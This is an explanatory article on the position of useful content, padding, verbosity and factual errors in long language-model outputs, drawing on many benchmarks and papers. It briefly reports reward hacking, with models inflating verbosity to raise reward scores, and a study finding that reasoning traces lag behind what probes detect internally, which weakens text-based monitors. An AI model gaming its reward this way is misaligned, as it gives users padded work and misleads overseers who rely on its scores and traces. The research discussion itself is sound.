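# Where the useful content sits in long AI outputs, and how position, truncation and compression measure it

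## What is useful content in a model's output, and why does its position matter?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in order and often produce more than the task needs. A user who asks for a cooking temperature may get a greeting, the temperature, an explanation of the bacteria involved and a summary of all three. The useful content is the part that does the task, and it is seldom spread evenly through the output. Its position determines how much of it a reader gets from the first few lines. Position also matters to developers who want to train models to write less, because cutting text without checking where the answer is can remove the answer and leave the greeting.

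### Tokens, responses and reasoning traces

A model produces its output in tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, defines them as words, parts of words or characters. Three hundred tokens come to a little over 200 English words. The model predicts each token from the user's prompt and its own output so far, so it cannot go back and change an early token in light of a later one. A prefix is the part of an output from its first token to a chosen point. Truncation means cutting the output at that point and using only the prefix.

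Many current models write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step working, before the response that the user sees. Users may never see the trace itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returns either a summary of the trace or nothing, and charges the same for the thinking in both cases. A two-line response can therefore follow a long and expensive trace. Useless text in a response wastes the reader's time. A trace often has no reader, so its text is useful if it improves the answer.

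### How preferences become a reward

Models write at the length they do partly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

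The preferences come as pairs: a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

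In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. The score is an imperfect proxy for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways in which models raise their scores without doing the task better, lists verbosity among them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the model can pick up the same habits.

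A rater's verdict covers a whole response and doesn't identify which sentence persuaded the rater. The reward model likewise gives the full text a single score, which developers usually read off at the final token. If raters pick a response for its opening and a long recap follows, training tends to make both the opening and the recap more likely.

### A 300-token response

Suppose a user asks what temperature chicken has to reach before it is safe to eat, and the model replies in 300 tokens:

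| Part | Tokens | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesies | 1–20 | 20 | Thanks for the question, a promise to help |
| Core answer | 21–80 | 60 | 74 °C in the thickest part, and how to check it with a thermometer |
| Supporting detail | 81–200 | 120 | Why a lower temperature also works if the cook holds it for longer |
| Recap | 201–300 | 100 | The same points again |

For *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) read several hundred responses and settled on six kinds of text: the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanation, conversational courtesies, redundant restatement and irrelevant matter. The parts used here follow that scheme, with some kinds merged. The core answer is the shortest part of a response that correctly and clearly does what the user asked. Padding is text that an editor could remove without losing anything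 the task needs.

Whether the supporting detail is useful depends on the reader's task. Someone with dinner in the oven needs only the core answer, so 60 of the 300 tokens are useful, or 20%. Someone who asks the same question but plans to cook the bird slowly at 63 °C needs the detail most of all, so 180 tokens of the same response are useful, or 60%. A padding figure for a response therefore means little unless the task is specified. Poddar and colleagues mostly kept to factual questions because the shortest sufficient answer to a request for an opinion is hard to determine.

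A cumulative curve shows where the useful tokens fall in a response. Its height at token t is the percentage of all the response's useful tokens that appear in the first t tokens. For the cook in a hurry, the curve stays at zero for 20 tokens, climbs in a straight line to 100% at token 80, and stays there for the remaining 220. For the slow cook, it reaches a third at token 80, 72% at token 150, halfway through the text, and 100% at token 200. If the useful tokens were spread evenly through the response, the curve would be a straight diagonal, reaching 50% at the halfway point.

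If the supporting detail comes before the core answer, the amount of padding stays the same for both readers. But the hurried cook's curve now stays at zero until token 140, and anyone who stops reading at token 100 gets no temperature, whereas the original order would have given them everything by then. Counting padding therefore can't distinguish the two responses.

The curve simplifies by treating all useful tokens alike, although "74 °C" takes only a handful of them and the other fifty or so make the figure usable. Scoring nuggets, which are separate pieces of relevant information, would turn the slope into steps. The curve is also measured from the start of the output, so it gives all the credit for the temperature to whichever statement comes first. The recap counts as padding only because the core answer came earlier. A reader who skips to the end will still find the temperature there,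 and an editor could safely delete either statement as long as the other stayed.

### Three questions about position

So far "useful" has meant useful to a reader, and the first question is where the information that reader needs appears. A developer may instead want to know where the text that changes an evaluator's score appears. The evaluator might be a human rater, a reward model, or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores or compares responses. A researcher studying reasoning may want to know where the computation that produces a correct answer happens. These questions are easy to confuse, and they can point to different places in the same output.

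The best order for a reader is often the opposite of the best order for computing an answer. People who write for busy readers put the conclusion first, but a model that does this while writing from left to right has to choose its conclusion before it has written any working. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by giving models the same problems twice, once asking for the reasoning first and once for the answer first. For Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, the gap in accuracy ranged from 22% to 67% depending on the test set. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got only about 23% right when it had to answer first. The gap stayed under 15% for LLaDA, a diffusion model that drafts every position at once and settles the tokens it is most confident about first, though its accuracy on GSM8K was only around 55% in either order. Qwen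 therefore needed to write out working that a reader might skip. A reasoning trace eases this conflict because the model can do its working there and still open the response with the conclusion. This means that text which is safe to cut from a response may be harmful to cut from a trace.

The text can also lag behind the computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final multiple-choice answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from prefixes of their reasoning traces. They used a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations; forced answering, which cuts the trace short and makes the model choose an answer; and a monitor, which is a second language model that looks for a conclusion in the written text alone. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probe and forced answers were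 highly accurate from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved together as the trace went on. The contrast was sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

Where the answer appears in a trace is therefore a poor guide to where the model arrived at it, at least on easy questions. The probe result shows only that the activations contain information about the answer, not that the model has finished working.

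The text that sways a model reading a finished solution may have little to do with the working in it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of how models use written reasoning, describes giving a model worked solutions that contained a wrong answer. The model adopted that answer 59% of the time when it was the last step and 2% of the time when it was in a header above the question. A few tokens can therefore influence a model more than many lines of working because of their position. The model was solving problems rather than grading solutions, so the result is only suggestive for AI judges.

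Ordinary reward models don't provide a reliable running score as a response unfolds. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) points out that training uses only the score at the final token, and the scores at earlier tokens are mostly noise. In a test of seven such models, scores taken halfway through pairs of responses identified the preferred response between 48% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

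Nikulkov then added terms to the training objective that push the score at every token towards a prediction of the final score, which makes the difference in score between neighbouring tokens informative. In his example, a user asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the response has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers as correct ones follow. In another response, the score falls when the list continues to an eleventh number. The informative changes in score therefore come at a mistake and at an unneeded extra number, although the reader needs all ten numbers. Even these scores predict how the finished response will do, given how such responses usually continue, and do not measure the worth of the prefix by itself.

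### Who bears the cost

Readers spend more time reaching a core answer that comes late, but its position doesn't change the bill for whoever pays by the token. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the strongest public models, lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the chicken response would cost 1.2 cents. The recap makes up 0.4 cents of that, or $4,000 over a million such responses. Poddar and colleagues report that energy use also depends largely on the length of the output and hardly at all on the difficulty of the task. Moving the core answer to the front therefore saves money and energy only if something stops the model after it gives that answer.

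Position also matters for raters, because what they skip can end up in training. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse tracking to follow 59 crowd workers as they questioned language models and rated the responses. On average, the workers gave more attention to the early part of a response, and they moved on from it more slowly when the response was longer. Individuals varied a lot. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back over what they had seen, and some barely read the response at all. Webcam tracking is coarse, but the researchers had already dropped 24 workers after checking how much text people viewed and how well they summarised it, so the remaining group may well have read more carefully than raters usually do.

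Workers who read further into a response were also more likely to prefer it, which Chang and colleagues attribute to people finishing what they like. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), a smaller eye-tracking study with 24 participants, also found distinct reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred responses. Length may in turn affect preference, since, as Lambert notes, longer answers can feel more thorough to people who judge them quickly. A rater who stops at token 80 of the chicken response still rates all 300 tokens, and the unread recap may help the response win by making it look complete.

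## How much of an answer is padding, and where does the core answer sit?

The 300-token chicken response is a made-up example. Poddar and colleagues labeled each stretch of text in 500 real responses with one of their six categories. The responses were spread evenly over ten models and five sets of mostly factual questions.

| Category | Share of the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core answer | 42% | "Paris", for a user who asks for the capital of France |
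| Additional helpful information | 21% | Paris is a centre of art and culture |
| Irrelevant text | 18% | A remark about American recipes after naming Columbus |
| Explanation | 11.5% | The steps for adding 2 and 2 |
| Courtesies | 5% | An offer of further help |
| Restatement | about 2% (the remainder) | A closing summary |

A reader who wants only the fact could skip 58% of this text, while one who also wants background and explanations could skip about a quarter. The annotators did not check whether the core answers were correct, so some of the 42% of the text they make up may be wrong.

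Two of the researchers labelled the responses. Both labelled the first 50, and their labels matched with an F-measure of 0.764, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about restatement, because bits of answer, extra information and repetition often ran together, so the 2% for restatement is the least reliable figure in the table. Poddar and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an annotator, but it scored only 0.391 against the human labels, too low for it to label more responses without people.

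The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and a few of them probably account for much of the 18% for irrelevant text. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged more than 1,200 tokens on every question set, including one whose reference answers averaged four tokens. One annotated response converts a time between American and Australian zones, then moves on to sunset times, Halloween and the weather. The model failed to stop, which is a different problem from being too thorough. Newer models in the sample gave more background and explanation than older ones, so a repeat with today's models might well find more of both and less irrelevant text.

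### Where the core answer starts

The core answer came at the beginning of about 81% of the annotated responses. In the other 19%, courtesies usually came first, but the delay was probably short, since courtesies make up only 5% of the text overall.

Sometimes the core answer comes later in the response. When asked how many metres there are in 29 cm, Gemma-2-9B gave the conversion rule and the division before the answer, 0.29 metres. Truncating that response to its first half would keep the method but not the answer.

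The 19% figure measures only whether the answer comes first. It doesn't show how far into the text a late answer starts, or where any answer ends, so for most responses it gives the start of the cumulative curve but not its slope. It also comes from questions whose answer is often a name or a number, which is easy to put in an opening sentence.

Because answers can come late in a response, Poddar and colleagues shortened responses with prompts rather than truncation. Telling the models to give only the minimal answer cut length by about 60% on average. The researchers checked quality by measuring how much the wording of each response overlapped with a reference answer. Precision, the share of the response that matches the reference, rose a lot. Recall, the share of the reference that the response covers, fell. The researchers call this fall marginal, which is true for some models, but recall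 for Gemma-2-9B fell from 57% to 37%. Putting the same fact in other words can also lower recall, so the drop doesn't prove that information went missing, but it is too large to assume that the prompt removed only padding.

### Excess length on simple questions

Annotation by hand is slow. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, got round it by choosing prompts for which a short reply is plainly enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 of them: 60 unclear inputs such as a lone emoji or the number 42, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt the researchers wrote the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A response's score is the number of characters it runs beyond that minimum:

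excess = max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer)

If the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water is "0", a 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities has an excess of 146. The researchers take the median excess for each of the three kinds of prompt, and a model's index is the average of the three medians. They leave out formatting marks and the reasoning trace. These are five of the 76 models they tested:

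| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| gpt-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| claude-opus-4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| glm-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

There is little evidence that chatbots have become wordier over time, although the least wordy model, gpt-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and index was 0.21, so the date accounts for about 4% of the variation. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The published results cover only models available by the end of 2025.

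The gap in excess length between gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-5.2 comes almost entirely from unclear inputs. gpt-5.2 adds only 14 more characters on facts and 7 more on code. When the input was just "42", its reply included a reference to the joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and a question about what the user wanted to do with the number. The benchmark counts nearly all of that as excess, although a user who had a reason for typing 42 might find a list of options helpful.

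Moving a model's reasoning into a separate trace doesn't reliably shorten its response either. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2's index fell from 426 to 215, but qwen-plus's rose from 267 to 800 and gpt-5.2's barely changed.

The YapBench score, like any count of padding, does not depend on where the answer appears in a response. Borisov and colleagues print long responses to factual questions about the smallest planet, the largest desert and the discovery of penicillin, and all three give the answer in the first or second sentence. They chose these examples to illustrate wordiness, so the examples are only weak evidence of where answers usually appear, but they fit the pattern in the annotated responses.

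The benchmark doesn't check correctness because the researchers consider its questions easy enough for almost any model to answer. It also leaves out tasks where detail helps, such as teaching or step-by-step instructions, which the researchers plan to add as a control. Until they do, a model could get a good index by answering every request tersely, even when the user needs detail.

Medians also don't show how long the worst responses get. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, studied 14,301 responses from GPT-4o and found that extreme lengths become more common as word selection becomes more random. Borisov and colleagues turned randomness off wherever a provider allowed it, so extremely long responses may be more common in everyday use than in the benchmark.

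This research assumes that users want the short version. Borisov and colleagues support that assumption with two earlier studies, one on explanations of search results and one from 2021 on the mental effort of using chatbots. The first didn't concern chatbot answers and the second predates ChatGPT, so both are only indirect evidence. Poddar and colleagues did not measure satisfaction, and accept that some users may like the extra content. Researchers could test the assumption directly by giving people a full response and an edited one with the same core answer, for a task they need to do, and asking which they prefer.

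### Do extra words cause mistakes?

Extra words take time and money, and they may also be a sign that the answer is wrong. In *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) gave 14 models questions with reference answers of a few words and told them to reply as concisely as possible, ideally in a single phrase. When a model used redundant words anyway, the researchers called it verbosity compensation, by analogy with people who talk around a question when they are unsure. An earlier version of the paper, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), defined it as text that could be compressed without losing information, and counted any response over three tokens as verbose. For the published version, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared each response with the reference answer and judged whether it was verbose. Its judgments matched human ones on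 93 of 100 responses.

Every model did this on every question set. GPT-4o was verbose on 15% of questions adapted from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and on 50% of questions about books and film scripts. The researchers read verbose responses that were not fully correct and found five types:

- **Ambiguity:** "It is very large", when the question asked for the size of a dataset and the answer was 3,029.
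- **Repeating the question:** "Pistacia has more species", when one name would do.
- **Enumerating:** "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the answer was bunny costumes.
- **Extra detail:** a sprinter's name followed by his time.
- **Extra formatting:** needless quotation marks or symbols.

Only some of this is padding. An editor can delete a repeated question and keep the answer, but deleting "It is very large" leaves nothing, because that response has no core answer. The researchers sorted only responses that were at least partly wrong, so the five types describe failed answers better than wordy answers in general.

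Concise responses had higher recall than verbose ones, by 8.57 percentage points on average. Recall here is the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the response. It doesn't penalise extra words, so it should if anything favour longer responses. On questions about research papers, Llama-3-70B scored 53% when concise and 29% when verbose. Verbose responses sometimes did better, as with Gemini 1.0 Pro, which scored about ten points higher when verbose on the book and film questions.

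Verbose responses also came with more uncertainty. For models with open weights, the researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words it writes. Two examples from Llama-3-8B show how uncertainty could produce extra words. When the model correctly gave a sample size of 34,432, it put 98% of its probability on "34", the start of the number. When asked for an average sentence length, where the answer was 15.5, it put 48% on "Average", 29% on an opening quotation mark and only 18% on "15". It began with "Average", which had to be followed by more words, and those led to the wrong number, 16.5.

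This suggests that hard questions cause both the extra words and the errors. A truncation test also supports this. When Zhang and colleagues cut Llama-3-8B's verbose responses to their first four tokens, recall fell only from 44.9% to 43.1%, so the right words, when they appeared, were nearly always in those four tokens. Extra words after a correct answer cannot lower recall, so a low score means that the right words never appeared.

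Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate wordiness from question difficulty by pooling all 14 models' answers to the same test questions. Gaps of 6 to 16 points remained. Wordiness still may not explain these gaps, because a weaker model may be both wordier and more often wrong, and a hard question can draw verbose answers from most of the models.

*TopBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions that call for predictions from tables, compares the same models with and without the ability to run code. Some open-weight models wrote long, convoluted arguments for rough estimates when they had to do the arithmetic in text. Their responses became much shorter when they could run code. The tool made the task easier, which fits the idea that harder tasks lead to longer responses, but it also let the models put their working in the code instead of the response.

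Some evidence suggests that extra words can do harm. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) in which models trained with RLHF were given questions whose answer was already in the prompt. The models still wrote out long calculations and often introduced mistakes, which can't be explained by the difficulty of the questions. Each unneeded calculation step adds another chance of a mistake, unlike a redundant phrase around a name.

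In short factual answers, verbosity looks more like a sign of error than a cause of it, so training a model to drop the extra words would probably leave most of the errors in place and might remove a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues used this warning to decide when to pass a question from a weaker model to a stronger one. On the research-paper questions, Mistral-7B gave verbose answers 64% of the time and GPT-4o 32%, while the two together did so 17% of the time.

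### Longer documents

A legal opinion or a plan may need dozens of points, so its core answer can't fit in the first sentence. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 413 questions on US law. The models were released in the first half of 2026 and could search the web and case law. Practising lawyers wrote a reference answer to each question and listed the points a correct answer must include, nine on average. An answer passed only if it included every point and its sources were verified.

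The lawyers' answers averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words and passed 38.5% of the time, while GPT-5.5 averaged about 990 and passed 40%. If 536 words are enough, over three quarters of a typical Sonnet answer is surplus. The lawyers' length is a harsh standard, though, because the lawyers who set each question also wrote the answer and the marking criteria, so they knew exactly what to include. Across all 13 models, longer answers had higher pass rates, the reverse of the pattern in short factual answers. Drozdov and colleagues attribute this to more capable models writing more, and GPT-5.5's result supports that explanation.

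They did not measure position, but they read the answers in the small public sample. Much of the extra length came from headings, background law and legal tests that nobody was disputing. The models tended to cover the issue, the rule, its application and then the conclusion, whereas the lawyers stated the holding and the authorities directly. The models' order puts the conclusion last, so the front-loading seen in short factual answers may not carry over. But an answer in that form can still open with a short summary, and the sample had only five questions.

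Cutting long documents short loses useful content. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), models read a packet of ten to twelve documents about a fictional military crisis and wrote a planning brief. An AI judge marked the briefs against 1,257 requirements from experts across ten crises. The prompt set a 3,000-word limit, and the researchers discarded anything beyond it before marking. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged over 5,200 words and exceeded the limit every time. It scored 0.371 on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1, behind Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 0.410 and never reached the limit.

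Without the limit, 18 of the 20 models scored higher, and the average gain across all 20 was 0.098. The extra words added much less per word than the first ones, though. When GPT-6 Astra went from 2,333 words to 7,084, its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562. Per thousand words, the additional text added about a thirteenth as much to the score as the short brief had. A length limit therefore removes some needed content along with a lot that adds little.

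This comparison measures the value of a longer brief, which isn't quite the same as the value of its later pages. The models wrote new briefs without the limit and may have spread the additional points throughout. The prompt also listed twelve topics in a set order, with the one-sentence statement of the mission eighth, so we can't tell from the briefs whether the models would have put it first.

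## Do the later parts of a long answer contain more errors?

The extra pages of a planning brief are useful only if they are accurate. In factual writing, later text tends to be less accurate than earlier text. In biographies written by GPT-4o, the gap is a few percentage points, mostly between the first and second sentences. The cause is less clear, and it matters to anyone deciding what to cut.

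### Scoring an answer fact by fact

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so researchers score it in pieces. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that most later work builds on. A person or a language model breaks the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born in 1942" contains three. A checker then looks for each fact in a trusted source such as Wikipedia:

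factual precision = supported facts / all atomic facts

An atomic fact is like a nugget, but it has to be checkable rather than relevant. The average sentence in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so scoring whole sentences would have lost a lot of detail. To measure the effect of position, researchers group the facts by how far through the response they come and average each group's precision over many responses. Min and colleagues found lower precision in the later parts for all three systems they tested, including PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

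Precision ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called VeriScore that combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to the number a good answer should contain. If that number is 20, a response with ten claims, all correct, has perfect precision but an overall score of 0.67.

A bigger problem for comparing positions is that reference sources leave out minor facts, which are probably more common late in a response. When Min and colleagues reread 30 of PerplexityAI's "unsupported" facts, 10% were labelling errors, typically because the person's Wikipedia page didn't mention the detail. Some of the apparent decline in accuracy may therefore come from gaps in the reference sources.

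Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, reduced this problem by searching Google for any fact that Wikipedia didn't support. Their verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 facts, compared with 70% for the original method.

### How far accuracy falls

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

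These are averages over whole responses, so they understate how much accuracy drops in the added text. Suppose the 500-word biography repeats the facts in the 100-word one and adds new ones at the same rate per word. Accuracy for the new facts would be about 89.5%, five percentage points lower than for the original ones. The long version would contain nearly five times as many correct facts and more than eight times as many errors.

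Most of the decline comes between the first and second sentences. In ordinary biographies, the first sentence scored 97.1% and the second 92.0%, while all sentences from the second onward averaged 90.8%. The first sentence of a biography usually gives a nationality, a profession and a date of birth, which are among the easiest facts to get right.

### Three explanations for the fall

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, starting with error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others. They altered the facts in GPT-4o's first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had the model continue.

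| First sentence | Its precision | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| With false details | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false details barely affected what followed. Errors in unaltered biographies didn't cluster much either. The correlation between an error in one fact and an error in the next was only about 0.1, and close to zero for facts further apart. But a wrong birthday affects little else in a biography. Giving Ford the wrong profession would have been a harder test, because the model might have had to generate false career details to match.

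A second possibility is that models become less accurate because they have more text to take into account. The researchers had GPT-4o write 100 to 500 words about a person's early life, followed by 200 words about the person's career. Precision in the career section was 92.5% after the shortest opening and 92.3% after one of about 400 words. When the opening covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly with length. This is evidence against long context as a cause of errors in biographies of ordinary length, but 500 words is too short to show whether it causes errors in a report of several thousand.

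Zhao and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, the exhaustion of reliable facts, in which the model uses its most reliable facts first and less reliable ones when it has to keep writing. To test this, they compared 400-word responses on one topic with 400-word responses split equally between two. They pooled the results so that each topic contributed the same number of words to each condition. Splitting the response raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life. Total length was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain why 200 words on a topic were more accurate than 400.

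One of their own examples fits this explanation badly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly gives 2009 as the year he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, while the 100-word version gave February 2010. The model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment, since it gave a different date in the shorter response.

If exhaustion is the main cause, a developer should remove the least reliable claims wherever they are, rather than cut off the end. Luo and colleagues tried something like this by checking the claims in a model's reasoning trace against web searches, then having GPT-5 revise the response to drop or soften whatever rested on unreliable steps. Over 1,000 examples, the average VeriScore rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. Much of that gain came from the web searches, but models can partly learn to judge reliability themselves. After training on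 such examples, Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 69.1. Luo and colleagues didn't measure where in the responses the removed claims had been.

### Summaries, where the source is in the prompt

A model that summarises a document has the facts in front of it, so it shouldn't run out of them in the same way. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, still found more errors near the end. They gave four models documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for summaries up to about 30% as long. A smaller model scored how strongly the source supported each atomic fact, from 0 to 1. The researchers cut every summary into five equal bins and calculated:

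sensitivity = 100 × (average score of the first four bins − score of the last bin)

A positive number means that the end is less faithful to the source than the rest. These are some of the results for long summaries of Wikipedia articles:

| Model and source length | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
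| Mistral 7B, 7,000 tokens | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

The Llama row comes from the main text. An appendix lists the same numbers for GPT-4o mini and shows a smaller fall for Llama, from 0.74 to 0.67, with a sensitivity of 9.0. The last bin has the lowest score in both versions. Mistral had a sensitivity of zero or less at six of the eight source lengths, but its summaries got worse at the end when the source was 5,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

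Yang and colleagues say the problem is worse in long summaries. Their appendix supports this for Llama and Qwen2.5, whose average sensitivity is higher for long summaries than for short ones, but the reverse is true for GPT-4o mini and Mistral. Mistral's short summaries, which averaged under 300 words, were weakest in the last bin at seven of the eight source lengths. So the drop seems to depend more on reaching the end of a summary than on reaching a certain number of words.

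Scores may fall at the end because models tend to close with a general statement. The scoring compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match, so a true statement that draws on several passages can score badly. To check whether all summaries decline, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's summaries of the same articles fell below 0.6 in the final part. But the human summaries are lists of highlights, which have little need for a concluding sentence, so general closing statements could still explain the decline in Llama's scores.

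The researchers explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when choosing the next one. They argue that as a summary grows, the model gives more weight to its own text and less to the source. In Llama, the attention weights they measured for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences, while in Mistral all three were similar. This fits the results for long summaries, but it is a correlation across two models, and it doesn't easily explain Mistral's weak endings in short summaries.

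Their attempts to fix the problem give mixed support to the idea that neglect of the source causes the weak endings. Llama's sensitivity fell from 10.3 to 2.0 when it summarised the document in chunks and then merged the results. Chunking may help by keeping the source close by, or just by making the task easier. AdaCAD, a method that adjusts word choice to favour the source over what the model learned in training, improved the first four bins but left the last at 0.64. If neglect of the source were the cause, the last bin should have gained the most. Sensitivity rose to 15.8 even though no part of the summary had become less faithful, so it should be read alongside the five bin scores behind it.

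A better test would ask for summaries that cover the same sections of a document in several different orders. The errors should move with the material if some of it is just harder to summarise, and stay at the end if attention is the problem. The experiment with career sections comes close to this test and is evidence against a pure effect of position, but GPT-4o was writing from memory, so the experiment did not test attention to a source document.

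### Are the opening facts just easier?

Models are much more accurate about well-known things. Min and colleagues found that the precision of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% to 16% as their subjects became more obscure. They suggested that facts mentioned early in a biography are more common in training data, which would make late facts less accurate even if position had no effect. The exhaustion hypothesis is nearly the same, except that it includes a role for length: a request for more words forces the model to use facts it knows less well.

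Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 small models for five specified facts about each of 600 topics, so the models didn't choose which facts to include. Accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. They also asked for each fact in a separate question. When the two results differed, the models were usually right in the short answer and wrong in the long one, so lack of knowledge can't explain those errors.

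The later facts may still have been harder. A language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and could easily have started with the most prominent fact. The results for the separate questions could show this, but the researchers don't break them down by position, and they didn't shuffle the order. Their scoring also counts a missing fact as wrong, so part of the decline may come from models leaving out the last items. The researchers report that accuracy rose after a run of correct facts and fell after a run of errors, but that could happen without one fact influencing another, because half of the topics were popular and half obscure. A model that has just got four facts right is probably writing about a popular topic.

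*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) comes closest to removing differences in difficulty, and it tests newer models. Its benchmark, SALT, has six tasks with long answers that a program can check exactly, such as multiplying matrices or predicting the output of code. Across more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, the early parts of answers were more accurate than the later parts.

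In one task the model swaps A with T and C with G in a string of DNA letters. Every letter is equally easy, and none depends on the ones before it. The researchers edited partly finished answers, making correct letters wrong or wrong letters correct, and had the model produce the next letter again. More errors in the earlier text made the next letter less likely to be right. Accuracy also fell as the answer grew, even with the share of earlier errors held constant, though 95% of that fall came within about the first 67 letters.

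These tasks are very different from the biography experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A string full of wrong letters can lead the model to infer a different rule, whereas a false birthday gives it no information about where someone went to school. Copying letters also requires the model to keep its place. If it skips one, most of the later letters will be out of position, and SALT's scoring counts them as wrong. Amit and colleagues found that more forgiving matching changed the results on some tasks. Their experiment shows that position and earlier errors can matter when the facts are equally easy, but it doesn't measure how much they matter in ordinary prose.

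### Contradictions in long fiction

A model writing a story can't run out of facts, because it invents them, but it can contradict itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an AI judge to find contradictions. Among the best models, GPT-5 averaged 0.09 contradictions per story and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37, in stories of around 9,000 words.

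The number of contradictions grew roughly linearly with length, so longer stories had more of them but not many more per word. *ConWriter* (2026), a study of a system for keeping stories consistent, also found that the error rate doesn't always rise with length.

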